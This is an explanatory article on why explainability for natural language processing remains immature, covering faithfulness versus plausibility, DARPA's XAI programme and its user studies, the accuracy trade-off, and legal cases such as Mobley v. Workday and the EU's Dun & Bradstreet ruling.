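# Why explainability for natural language processing is still an immature field, and why demand for it has grown

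## What does it mean to explain a language model's output?

Explainable natural language processing is artificial intelligence research that tries to show people why a model produced a given output from a given text. Natural language processing (NLP) covers most of what computers do with human language, including classifying texts (as spam or not spam, for example), translating, summarising, answering questions and writing new text. Neural networks now do nearly all of this work. They do it better than the programs they replaced, but people cannot follow how they get from input to output, so a doctor, loan applicant or engineer who wants to know why a model produced an output needs a separate explanation. Demand for these explanations has grown as the models have spread, but the field is young, and researchers still have trouble showing that their explanations are true.

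### From rules to weights

Early NLP systems were easier to explain. Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, describe traditional techniques, including handwritten rules, decision trees and logistic regression, as inherently explainable. Rules are the easiest to read. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give one that labels a review positive if it contains the word "love" without "don't" before it. Anyone can see how this rule works and find sentences it gets wrong, such as "Nobody could love this place", which it labels positive. A small decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a text, is about as easy to read.

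In linear models, such as logistic regression, engineers still chose the features (the properties of the text that the model uses), but a learning algorithm set each feature's weight from labelled examples. These models were still transparent, meaning simple enough for a person to read directly.

Suppose such a model classifies restaurant reviews as positive or negative by counting words. Each word has a weight, which is above zero if the word suggests a positive review and below zero if it suggests a negative one. For each review, the model adds up the weights of the words, counting repeats, and then adds a constant called the bias. Suppose it receives the sentence "The food was not bad".

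| Part of the sum | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Bias | +0.2 |
| "the", "food", "was" | 0 |
| "not" | −0.9 |
| "bad" | −1.7 |
| Total | −2.4 |

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the total z into a probability. A total of 0 gives 0.5, and −2.4 gives 1/(1 + e^2.4), or about 0.08. The model therefore gives the review an 8 percent chance of being positive and labels it negative.

That is wrong, and the table shows why. "Not" and "bad" each count against the review, and the sum doesn't reflect that they stand side by side. Adjusting the weights can't solve the problem. Take four reviews that call the food "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad". A correct model needs totals above zero for "good" and "not bad", and below zero for "bad" and "not good". The totals for "good" and "not bad" add up to twice the bias plus the weights of "good", "not" and "bad". The totals for "bad" and "not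 good" add up to the same number, which can't be both above and below zero. The engineer has to change the list of features instead. Adding the pair "not bad" as its own feature, with a weight of +4.0, raises the total to 1.6 and the probability of "positive" to about 0.83.

A readable sum can also show that a model reached the right answer for odd reasons. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a reviewer who calls a film hokey and second-rate but still enjoyed it. Their model, with six features and weights chosen for illustration, correctly labels the review "positive" with a probability of 0.70. The terms in its sum include 7.5 for three positive words, −10 for two negative words, and 2.93 for the review's length (strictly, the logarithm of its 66 words and punctuation marks). Without the length term, the total would fall from 0.83 to −2.1 and the probability to about 0.11, so a reader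 who doubts that length is evidence of enjoyment can see how much it affected the result.

This readability has limits. Billa (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, treats linear models as open to inspection because the size and sign of each weight directly indicate what a feature contributes. That is true of the model's sum, but a weight is not a fact about the world, because it depends on which other features the model includes. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that the association between flu risk and vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age and infancy. Similarly, retraining the restaurant model with "not bad" as a feature would probably change the weights of "not" and "bad". Lipton also cautions that a linear model with enough features, or a long enough list of rules, can be harder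 to understand than a compact neural network. Repairing the restaurant model by adding phrases would make it larger in this way, since "not at all bad" and "far from bad" would each need its own feature.

### Why the parameters of a neural network do not help

Jurafsky and Martin say the field moved to systems that learn their own features because designing features by hand takes a great deal of labour. They describe a neural network as a series of logistic regression classifiers stacked on top of each other, which helps to show how it becomes hard to interpret. The first layer computes many weighted sums of the input, applies a nonlinear function such as the logistic to each, and passes the results to the next layer, which treats them as its own input features, and so on. Some of those intermediate numbers may well rise when "not" stands near "bad". With suitable training, the network labels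 "The food was not bad" as positive, but no short list of numbers explains why.

The reason for a language model's output is hard to find even for someone with a copy of the network and all its parameters, the numbers set by training. Lipton's strictest test of transparency is whether a person could take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that such systems adjust billions of weights during training. A network with one billion weights needs roughly a billion multiplications for each word it processes. At one multiplication per second, without sleep, a person would need about 32 years to process a single word.

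The larger obstacle is not time but that the intermediate figures have no names. After 32 years, the person would have only these figures and the output, which was available at the start. In the word-count model, "bad" has a weight of −1.7, which makes the same contribution in every review. The network contains no such number. It first turns each word into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. El Zini and Awad (2022) note in *On the Explainability of Natural Language Processing Deep Models* that any one position in such a list is active for words of quite different types, so it stands for no particular meaning or grammatical role. Later layers then combine the lists, so the effect of "bad" on the output depends on the words around it. This allows the network to handle "not bad" correctly, but it also prevents anyone from identifying one weight as the reason for the output.

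People call a model a black box when they cannot follow its steps from input to output, even when they can see its parameters. In *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021) contrast linear regression, whose few parameters can themselves serve as the explanation, with deep networks, whose computations are hard for both experts and laypeople to understand.

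Text generation complicates explanation further because each output involves many predictions. Predicting the next word is itself a kind of classification, as Jurafsky and Martin observe, with every word in the vocabulary as a possible class. A large language model is a neural network that makes this prediction repeatedly, so a 200-word answer takes roughly 200 classifications or more, each of which depends on the preceding words. "Why this output?" might then be a question about a single word, one claim, or the whole answer. The model will give reasons if a user asks, but Jurafsky and Martin warn that a language model may be unable to explain a label it has given a text. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still describes these models' reasoning processes as unclear to their users.

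### Kinds of explanation

Researchers disagree about what an explanation is, and many use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) offers a workable definition: to explain a system is to extract insights into one of its mechanisms and communicate them to the people concerned in terms they understand. Both parts are necessary. The figures −0.9 and −1.7 give insight into how the word-count model works, but a restaurant owner would need something more like "the program counted 'not' and 'bad' as two separate complaints".

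A local explanation accounts for one output, as the table above does for one review, while a global explanation accounts for how the model works in general. The word-count model's complete list of weights is a global explanation, and a person who has it can predict that the model will probably misjudge "not awful" too. Many local explanations can together support a general conclusion. For example, a hundred tables in which "not" counts against a favourable review would be fair evidence that the model cannot handle negation.

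Explanations also differ in where they come from. The word-count model is self-explaining, because the figures in the table are the ones that produced the label. A neural classifier usually needs a post-hoc explanation, which is obtained by an extra procedure after the model has produced its output. There are several families of such procedures, and a simple one is to delete a word and run the model again. Suppose a network gives "The food was not bad" a 0.9 probability of being positive, and gives "The food was bad" only 0.1. The difference of 0.8 is the score for "not". A built-in explanation is not necessarily more accurate than a post-hoc one. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs proof like any other. Their example is attention, a component of many networks that controls how strongly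 each word feeds into the next step. Researchers had treated attention weights as a ready-made explanation until later experiments cast doubt on them.

Jacovi and Goldberg's main concern is the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, which much of the earlier literature had blurred. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. Suppose another network also labels "The food was not bad" as positive, and the explanation given is "'not' reverses 'bad', so the reviewer was satisfied." Most readers would accept that. But suppose the network relies only on the word "food", because nearly all the training reviews containing it were favourable. "Food" would then be a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. The explanation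 would be plausible but unfaithful. A faithful explanation would be "The label is positive because the word 'food' appears", which most people would find absurd. Deleting "not" would show that the first explanation is unfaithful, because the output would hardly change.

The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations matters in practice because people cannot tell from a convincing explanation alone whether it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge would act on it with unwarranted confidence. They add that perfect faithfulness is too much to expect, because any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something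 out. It is more sensible to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. Language models have made the issue more pressing because they write fluent reasons on request. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, calls these self-explanations highly plausible and questionably faithful.

### Who the explanation is for

Sun adds utility to faithfulness and plausibility as a third quality, meaning whether the explanation helps people achieve what they were trying to do. That depends on who they are. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, include the audience in their definition of explainability, and they apply this even to logistic regression. The model is transparent to a statistician, but a lay reader may still need a chart or another aid to understand it. Their audiences include regulators and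 executives, but the sharpest differences are between the person affected by a decision, the person who uses the output, and the developer.

If a booking site ranks restaurants with the word-count model, the owner of a restaurant that has slipped down the ranking will want to know what counted against her and whether she can dispute it. She did not choose the model and has probably never seen it, so she needs a local explanation rather than a list of 20,000 weights. Lipton argues that an explanation for someone in her position should consist of claims that could turn out to be false, and should come with a way to contest the decision and have it changed. "This review counted as a complaint because it contains 'not' and 'bad'" meets the first condition, because the owner can reply that "not bad" is praise. It meets the second only if the booking site gives her a way to contest the ranking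 and have it changed.

An editor at the site uses the labels to choose which restaurants to feature. He has to decide whether to rely on this particular label, and he may have only seconds to do so. Luo and colleagues include the reader's available time among the things to establish before building an explainable system. A score for every word might be enough for a five-word review, but Calderon and Reichart warn that word-by-word scores become overwhelming for a long one. He might do better with a flag on labels that depend on a negation, so that he knows to read those reviews himself.

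The developer has to repair the model. One bad label gives her a place to start, but she needs a global explanation to learn how many other reviews the same fault affects, and perhaps access to internal components that would mean nothing to the owner or the editor. She also has the most immediate need for a faithful explanation. If the network relies on "food" but the explanation cites only "not", she will collect examples of negation, and the model will still label "The food was bad" as positive.

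## Who first asked for explanations, and what did they want them for?

The demand for explanations is older than neural networks. Most early AI programs drew inferences from rules that people had written and could print a trace of the steps. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics, let a physician ask how it had reached a conclusion and displayed the rules it had applied. Such a trace was faithful because it showed the rules that had produced the advice.

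Users still found the traces inadequate. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) gives two reasons: a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation, and the systems were too brittle for the complexity of the real world. One of MYCIN's rules shows how a faithful trace can fail to explain. The program did not recommend tetracycline for children under eight, and its trace could cite the rule. William Clancey, who tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, pointed out in 1983 that the program did not contain the reason for this one, which is that tetracycline stains developing teeth. A physician who doesn't know that can't judge whether to break the rule for a child with a life-threatening infection.

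Neural networks and other opaque models later took the place of these programs, and then there was no longer even a trace to print.

### The DARPA programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense, launched its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme in May 2017. David Gunning, the programme manager, had briefed prospective bidders on the plan nine months earlier. He expected to fund 8 to 12 development teams at $800,000 to $2 million a year each. DARPA chose 11, which at those rates would have cost about $9 million to $22 million a year for four years.

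The programme was meant for end users who depend on a system's decisions, recommendations or actions. Gunning and Aha give the example of an intelligence analyst. Software recommends items from a mass of video, images and other data, many of them false alarms, and the analyst has to decide which to report and which to pursue. Their other example is an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on missions and needs to know how it makes decisions in order to use it well next time. Both resemble the editor at the booking site. By 2021, Turek had added developers and regulators to the audiences in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, slides from his time managing the programme. He did not list people like the restaurant owner, whose claim to an explanation rests more on law than on military usefulness.

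DARPA wanted this user to be able to answer six questions: why the system did what it did, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. The first two questions call for local explanations, while the questions about when the system succeeds or fails call for a global one. DARPA's stated aim was for users to "appropriately trust" the system, so it would count as a success if a user relied less on a poor system after seeing its explanations.

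The plan put less emphasis on correcting errors. In his 2016 slides, Gunning put "perhaps" in brackets after the aim of conveying how to correct the system's mistakes. He also paired each of the six questions with something the user should be able to say afterwards, but he paired "How do I correct an error?" only with "I know why you erred". Knowing why a system erred is different from being able to correct it. The developer of the word-count model sees from the table why it misjudges "not bad", but she still has to add a feature and retrain the model. The evaluation framework treated correctability as "extra credit", and Gunning and Aha's 2019 table of measurements omits it.

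Gunning and Aha sort the technical work into three strategies. The first, deep explanation, alters a neural network so that it learns features people can name, or adds a part that generates explanations. A team at Raytheon BBN, a defence research company, matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that the system could report that an object was a bicycle because it had both. Another design trains a second network to write explanations, much as image-captioning networks write captions, without identifying the features the original network used. This gives little assurance that the explanations are faithful, since the second network can learn to write sentences that suit the picture regardless of what the first one did.

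One strategy, using interpretable models, replaces the opaque model with one that people can read, such as a list of if-then rules learned from data. Another, model induction, keeps the opaque model and fits a simpler model to its outputs on many inputs. According to *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), a survey of the field, model induction works with whichever technique currently performs best, but the explanation inherently differs from the way the system operates.

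Very little of the programme concerned text. Five teams worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomous systems and three on both. Gunning and Aha's summary of the first test problems lists text as data for only three of the 11 teams, those at the University of Texas at Dallas, Texas A&M University and Rutgers University. The Dallas team combined text with video, including scenes of people cooking. Teams at Berkeley, SRI International and Raytheon BBN worked on answering written questions about images, a task where most of the explanation concerns how the system interprets the image. Others worked on drones, driving, robots and computer games.

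DARPA planned to test explanations on people, which many researchers at the time did not do. Gunning and Aha argue that no automatic measure is enough, because an explanation's value lies in how it helps its user. Their plan compares four conditions: the new system without explanations, the same system with them, the same system with partial explanations, and a leading system that can't produce explanations. Comparing the first two isolates the effect of the explanations, and including the last can show whether making the system explainable reduced its accuracy. The researchers were to measure users' satisfaction, their mental models (their understanding of how the system works), their performance on the task, and whether they relied on the system at the right times. The plan has no separate category for faithfulness. Its table of measurements mentions an explanation's accuracy only as something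 for users to rate, and a user who can't see inside the model is poorly placed to rate it.

### What the user studies found

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies, according to Turek. Some 10,800 did so unsupervised, typically online, and a researcher guided the other 1,900. Participants preferred systems that gave explanations with their decisions over those that gave only decisions. The explanations improved their work only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. They were most useful when the system was wrong or the case was unusual, and the effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse. Turek gives no effect sizes. The preference is the weakest evidence that explanations work, since people may like an explanation that is false or that they never use.

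To explain a model that detects collapsed lungs in medical images, researchers at Rutgers and GE Healthcare showed radiologists examples chosen to illustrate what the model had learned. The radiologists could then predict the model's answer better than they could identify the condition. This is evidence of simulatability, meaning that people can predict a model's outputs after seeing its explanations, but it doesn't show that the radiologists made better diagnoses.

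No single format of explanation proved best. *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes a series of studies at Oregon State University. In the first, 124 people watched an AI player make 14 decisions in a simple strategy game, tried to predict each one, and wrote down how they thought the player worked. One group saw no explanations. Others saw maps of the parts of the scene that had influenced the player, bars showing the rewards it expected from each action, or both. Only the people who saw both described the player's workings significantly better than those who saw no explanations. Predictions were erratic in every group, and there was no evidence that anyone improved with practice.

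The Oregon group got a clearer result by changing what people did with the explanations. They adapted the US Army's after-action review, in which participants state what should have happened, establish what did happen, and discuss why. In a later experiment, people who knew strategy games but not AI looked for ten reasoning flaws in a different AI player. Everyone had the same explanations, but those who followed the review procedure reported 13.2 problems on average, against 6.3 for the rest, and found a larger share of the real flaws. More of their reports were also correct, so they weren't simply reporting more. The comparison included no one who followed the procedure without explanations, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the explanations.

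*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a more basic difficulty met by researchers led by Charles River Analytics, a US company. They had trained an agent to play Amidar, a maze game, by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). It played about as well as a person and appeared to dodge its enemies. The team wanted to produce explanations such as "it turned west to avoid the enemy, and would have gone straight on otherwise". But the agent did not react consistently when they changed the situation, and after much debugging they began to suspect the agent instead of their explanation software. When they removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited or moved the player elsewhere, the score fell sharply. The agent had memorised good moves for familiar positions and had no general rule for avoiding enemies,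 so any explanation that mentioned avoidance would have been false.

The same team's final study, in the strategy game StarCraft II, had better results. Participants defended a base with two groups of soldiers and could hand one group to an AI helper. The researchers had planted faults in the helper, and one version stopped fighting whenever an enemy stood in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. After seeing explanations, participants chose better when to use the helper, and some used their own soldiers to lure enemies out of the quadrant that triggered the fault. Druce and colleagues found no evidence of a significant improvement without explanations. The conditions were favourable, though. A planted fault can be described briefly and exactly, which may not be true of a trained network's faults. The experimenters also walked participants through the explanations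 and had them read each one aloud.

Even so, some participants understood a correct explanation and rejected it, saying that no human player would fail that way. They preferred explanations such as "It is scared of the big enemies". As with the "food" explanation in the restaurant example, the faithful explanation was the less plausible one.

One experiment from this circle of researchers did concern text. For *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (2020), Mohseni, Yang and colleagues, many of them at Texas A&M, built a site where people read news headlines and related articles and decided which stories to share and which to report as fake. Some had no assistance, some saw a prediction with a confidence level, and others also saw explanations in the form of highlighted words, the three most important sentences in an article, or charts of how much the headline,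 the articles and their sources had contributed to the prediction.

The explanations did not improve people's performance, but they helped people form a more appropriate picture of the assistant and adjust their trust in it. The assistant's weaknesses make the first result unsurprising. It combined four models and was right 73.65 percent of the time, slightly worse than the best of the four alone. The researchers had also given every related article the same label as its headline, a method they acknowledge is noisy. An article debunking a false story would therefore have counted as false during training. The highlighted words came from attention weights, whose value as explanations other researchers were already disputing. Because the study tested a weak model with doubtful explanations, it provides little evidence about what a faithful explanation of a good text model would do.

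### What the research literature was aiming for

DARPA's programme coincided with a surge in publications on explainable AI. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues searched the Scopus database in December 2019 for works that mentioned explainable AI or related terms in their title, abstract or keywords. They found some interest in earlier years but date its spread through the research community to 2017. They connect the surge with the research agendas of governments and their agencies, though we can't tell from the dates alone how much of it DARPA caused.

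In a survey of about 400 works, they try to establish what the research was for. They regard Gunning's definition as incomplete because it covers understanding and trust but leaves out fairness, causality and other purposes. They offer their own audience-based definition and sort the literature by nine goals. The table below shows how many distinct works they list under each goal; a work can appear under several.

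| Goal | What an explanation is meant to do | Works listed |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | Give information about the model and its task to support a decision | 111 |
| Transferability | Show the model's limits, so that people can reuse what it has learned | 50 |
| Accessibility | Let non-experts take part in improving the model | 31 |
| Confidence | Show how stable and reliable the model is | 15 |
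| Fairness | Reveal bias in the model or its data | 14 |
| Trustworthiness | Show whether the model will act as intended | 9 |
| Interactivity | Let users question and adjust the model | 8 |
| Causality | Suggest causes that further research could test | 7 |
| Privacy awareness | Reveal what private information the model has stored | 1 |

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues note that several authors call trust the primary aim of explainable AI, yet their survey lists only nine works under it. They also doubt that trust should be the main test, since a model can earn it without being explainable. Informativeness is a popular aim partly because it is defined so broadly that almost any method that extracts something from a model can claim it. The survey notes that almost all papers on extracting rules from models give it as their justification. It also takes much less evidence to claim that a method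 is informative than to claim that users will trust the right outputs, which requires an experiment with people.

Correction is not among the nine goals either, although the survey's introduction argues that understanding a system can help people fix its flaws. The closest goals are accessibility and interactivity. DARPA had asked its teams about correction, though only for extra credit.

### Does an explainable model have to be less accurate?

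Both DARPA and the survey assumed that making a model more explainable usually reduces its performance. DARPA illustrated this with a graph of performance against explainability, with deep learning at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees at the other. Gunning showed versions of the graph in 2016 and 2019, and Turek showed one in 2021. They always described it as notional, and its points are not measurements. Gunning and Aha write that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between the two, while Barredo Arrieta and colleagues state the trade-off as a fact in their introduction. They also concede that gains in interpretability are hard to quantify, so the explainability axis has no agreed unit.

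Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, criticized the graph in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019). She objected that it rests on no particular dataset, and that comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a recent neural network would be unfair anyway. She argued that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features, if the data are properly prepared. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Three if-then rules using age, sex and number of previous offences predict rearrest about as accurately. She added that a readable model can become more accurate because people can see what is wrong with it, as the restaurant model did when the engineer added "not bad".

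Rudin also thought that important decisions shouldn't rely on explaining a black box afterwards. If an explanation matched the model in every case, it would be an equivalent model and nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90 percent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 percent, and the user doesn't know which those are. This is a strong argument against relying on one simple stand-in for a whole model, but a weaker one against a limited claim about one output. For example, "deleting 'not' lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1" can be exactly true without describing the rest of the model.

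It is much less certain how far her case extends to language. Age and number of offences are meaningful features on their own, but the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* observes that, almost by definition, "no clear-cut method" exists for the tasks people give to AI. The survey does recommend GA²M, a powerful class of readable models that add up a separate effect for each feature and for selected pairs of features. The restaurant model needed such a pair to handle "not bad". But a vocabulary of 20,000 words has about 200 million possible pairs, and "far from bad" involves three words.

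The DARPA teams' results make the graph look even less reliable. Turek reports that Guided Zoom, a Berkeley technique that uses explanation methods to check whether an image classifier is using the right evidence, raised accuracy from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on birds and from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on aircraft. The explanations improved the classifier's performance without making it easier to interpret. The Amidar agent's results suggest that the performance axis can mislead too. The agent scored well on the familiar game but badly after small changes, so the usual test had overstated its ability. Druce and colleagues conclude that a simpler and less capable AI may achieve more when working with a person than a complex one whose failures nobody can predict.

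More direct evidence on text comes from models designed to be readable. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Chung-En Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) add a layer to a language model in which each unit stands for a named concept. For restaurant reviews, one unit might stand for "praises the food" and another for "complains about the service". The final label is a weighted sum of the concept scores, so a person can read it much like the word-count table, except that a neural network has already dealt with "not bad". These models classified text about as well as ordinary ones, and sometimes better, which is evidence against a necessary trade-off, at least for this task. However, the gain in transparency is partial because the network that computes the concept scores remains opaque. The unit for "praises the food" could still respond to the word "food" alone.

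OpenAI's 2025 work on sparse circuits goes further into the network, where the trade-off between capability and interpretability reappears. The researchers trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, leaving few enough connections for people to trace how the model performs a simple task, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. Among models of a given size, those with more zeros had simpler workings but were less capable. Larger sparse models could be both more capable and easier to trace, so the trade-off is not fixed. But these models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the researchers could not yet interpret much of what they computed.

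## Which decisions and laws have made explanations a public demand?

DARPA planned for people who use a system's output. Much of the public pressure for explanations concerns people like the restaurant owner: a program they did not choose analyzes their words, and someone else acts on the result. In each of the three cases that follow, an explanation could have helped the people affected but would not have solved the whole problem.

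### Amazon's CV-screening tool

In 2014 Amazon began building software to pick the best job applicants from their CVs. Reuters made the project public in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a report based on five people familiar with it. A team in Edinburgh built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained them on CVs that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. The models learned to recognise about 50,000 terms, and the tool gave each candidate between one and five stars.

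By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool did not rate candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs.

A list of word weights exposes spurious cues such as "women's". A rejected candidate who learned that the word had lowered her rating would have had strong grounds for complaint. Amazon's developers made the programs neutral to those particular terms, but Dastin's sources said the models could still sort people in other discriminatory ways. For example, an explanation of one CV might list "executed" as a point in the applicant's favour, and neither she nor a recruiter would have any reason to object. The bias becomes visible only when someone compares the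 scores of many men and many women.

No explanation could have repaired the training data either. Problems with the data also led the tool to recommend unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. It is unclear whether anyone missed out on a job because of the tool. The sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but did not rely on them alone, while Amazon said that its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates.

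### An arrest over a greeting

In October 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian building worker because of a Facebook post. The post showed him leaning against a bulldozer at the West Bank settlement where he worked, with an Arabic caption meaning "good morning". Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. According to Haaretz's *Israel Arrests Palestinian Because Facebook Translated 'Good Morning' to 'Attack Them'* (2017), no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest, and the police released him after a few hours. Haaretz says the district police confirmed its account, but in Inquirer Technology's *Mistranslated 'good morning' FB post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), the police confirm only that they arrested a man by mistake on suspicion of incitement.

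The caption was a single colloquial word, literally something like "may He make them spend the morning". Readers commenting on *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, tried to work out what had gone wrong. One suggested that the software had swapped a letter and produced "slaughter them". Another found an obscure dictionary sense of the verb, "to attack by morning". A third possibility was that the software had dropped a letter and read a different word, which can mean "hurt". All three explanations are plausible, but they cannot all be right, and the discussion did not settle the matter. Facebook apologised, but in the statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database it said only that its translation systems had made an error.

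A score for each word would have been useless to the police, because the caption was only one word. An officer who couldn't read Arabic could not have judged an explanation about swapped letters. A short warning that the word was rare in the software's training data, if that was true, might have prompted someone to check. But a colleague who could read the caption would have been more useful than any explanation. The police procedure was at fault because it treated an automatic translation as grounds for an arrest, and a better explanation of the software would not have fixed that.

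### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used hiring software from Workday, a US supplier, and every application failed. One rejection arrived at 1:30 in the morning on a weekend, which made him suspect that no person had read his application, he recalls in Financial Express' *'Job application rejected at 1:30 AM'*. He sued Workday in February 2023. His case relies on disparate impact, a doctrine under which plaintiffs must show that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group but do not have to prove intent.

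Judge Rita Lin refused to end the case in July 2024 and accepted that Workday could plausibly be acting as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants to pursue the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked her to certify much larger classes covering race, sex, age and disability.

On 10 November 2026, Workday filed its opposition and asked the court to break up the group of people who had joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both documents. Workday argues that it is a vendor that made none of the disputed decisions, and that for most of the people in the group there is "no evidence" that its AI features scored them. It also says that applicants report the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature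 as from nearly 500 that had not. The court has yet to rule on the request to break up the group, and the hearing is set for March 2027, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

Mobley's first question is whether a person or a program rejected him. Only a record of what happened can settle that, and no explanation method can create one afterwards. If a tool had given him a low score, a local explanation could show him which parts of his application had lowered it. The plaintiffs allege that the software uses "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, which could count against people who have been ill. An explanation that cited a gap would give an applicant something specific to dispute. Another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, did receive some reasons. According to ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'*, the reason given in some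 of her rejections was that she lacked the minimum requirements, which she says she met. She could point to the alleged mistake, but the decisions did not change.

Even a perfect explanation of Mobley's own score would not prove disparate impact, because the claim concerns how groups of applicants fared. The plaintiffs have had trouble getting such evidence. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data or its customers' applicant data. She held that attorney-client privilege protected the testing data, and the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled the applicant data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, advise companies to have lawyers direct such testing so that it stays confidential.

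Workday says that its technology considers only job qualifications and ignores traits such as race and age. This is a kind of global explanation, but even if it is true, the technology could still rely on proxies for those traits. Amazon's tool, for example, learned to prefer men from the words on their CVs and did not need a separate entry for sex.

### Is there a right to an explanation?

In some areas, the law required reasons for decisions long before neural networks became dominant in NLP. Since the 1970s, US lenders that refuse credit have had to state the specific principal reasons, and saying that the applicant missed the qualifying score is not enough. Lenders usually list up to four standard reasons, such as card balances that are too high for the credit limits. This is manageable when a score is the sum of a few named features, as many credit scores are. US federal law gives job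 applicants no general right to be told why they were rejected.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, reaches much further. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but a company relying on that one must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Neither article mentions an explanation. Recital 71 does, but it is part of the preamble and therefore not binding.

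Scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR created a right to explanation. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that it would. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi denied this later that year in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They pointed out that legislators had dropped the right from the binding text, and argued that Article 15 might require companies to give only a general description of how a system works (a global explanation), not an explanation of a particular decision (a local one). Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in 2017 that the label mattered less than what "meaningful information" requires, which they thought depended on what a person needs to use their rights.

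The word "solely" also allows an employer to argue that the rule does not apply if a recruiter looked at a program's ranking before rejecting someone, because a human made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union limited this defense in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. Job applicants could try to apply this reasoning to a CV score, although an employer would reply that its recruiters also weigh other things.

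### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

In case C-203/22, the Court considered the explanation itself. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing about €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, notes that her credit score was in fact good, so a list of the factors behind it would hardly have explained the refusal. According to a Court of Justice of the European Union press release, an Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the GDPR because it gave CK no meaningful information and no sufficient reason for withholding it. The court enforcing that decision asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do in practice.

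On 27 February 2025, the Court ruled that a person in CK's position can require an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. This passage of the judgment, quoted by the German data protection blog datenschutz-notizen, also requires the explanation to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. CK must be able to understand which of her data the agency used, and how. The Court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. It suggested that telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result might be enough.

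Stibbe's *CJEU confirms "right of explanation"*, a law firm's commentary, treats the ruling as settling that the right exists. That seems correct for decisions under Article 22, but the ruling does not help people whose cases fall outside that article because a human made the final decision.

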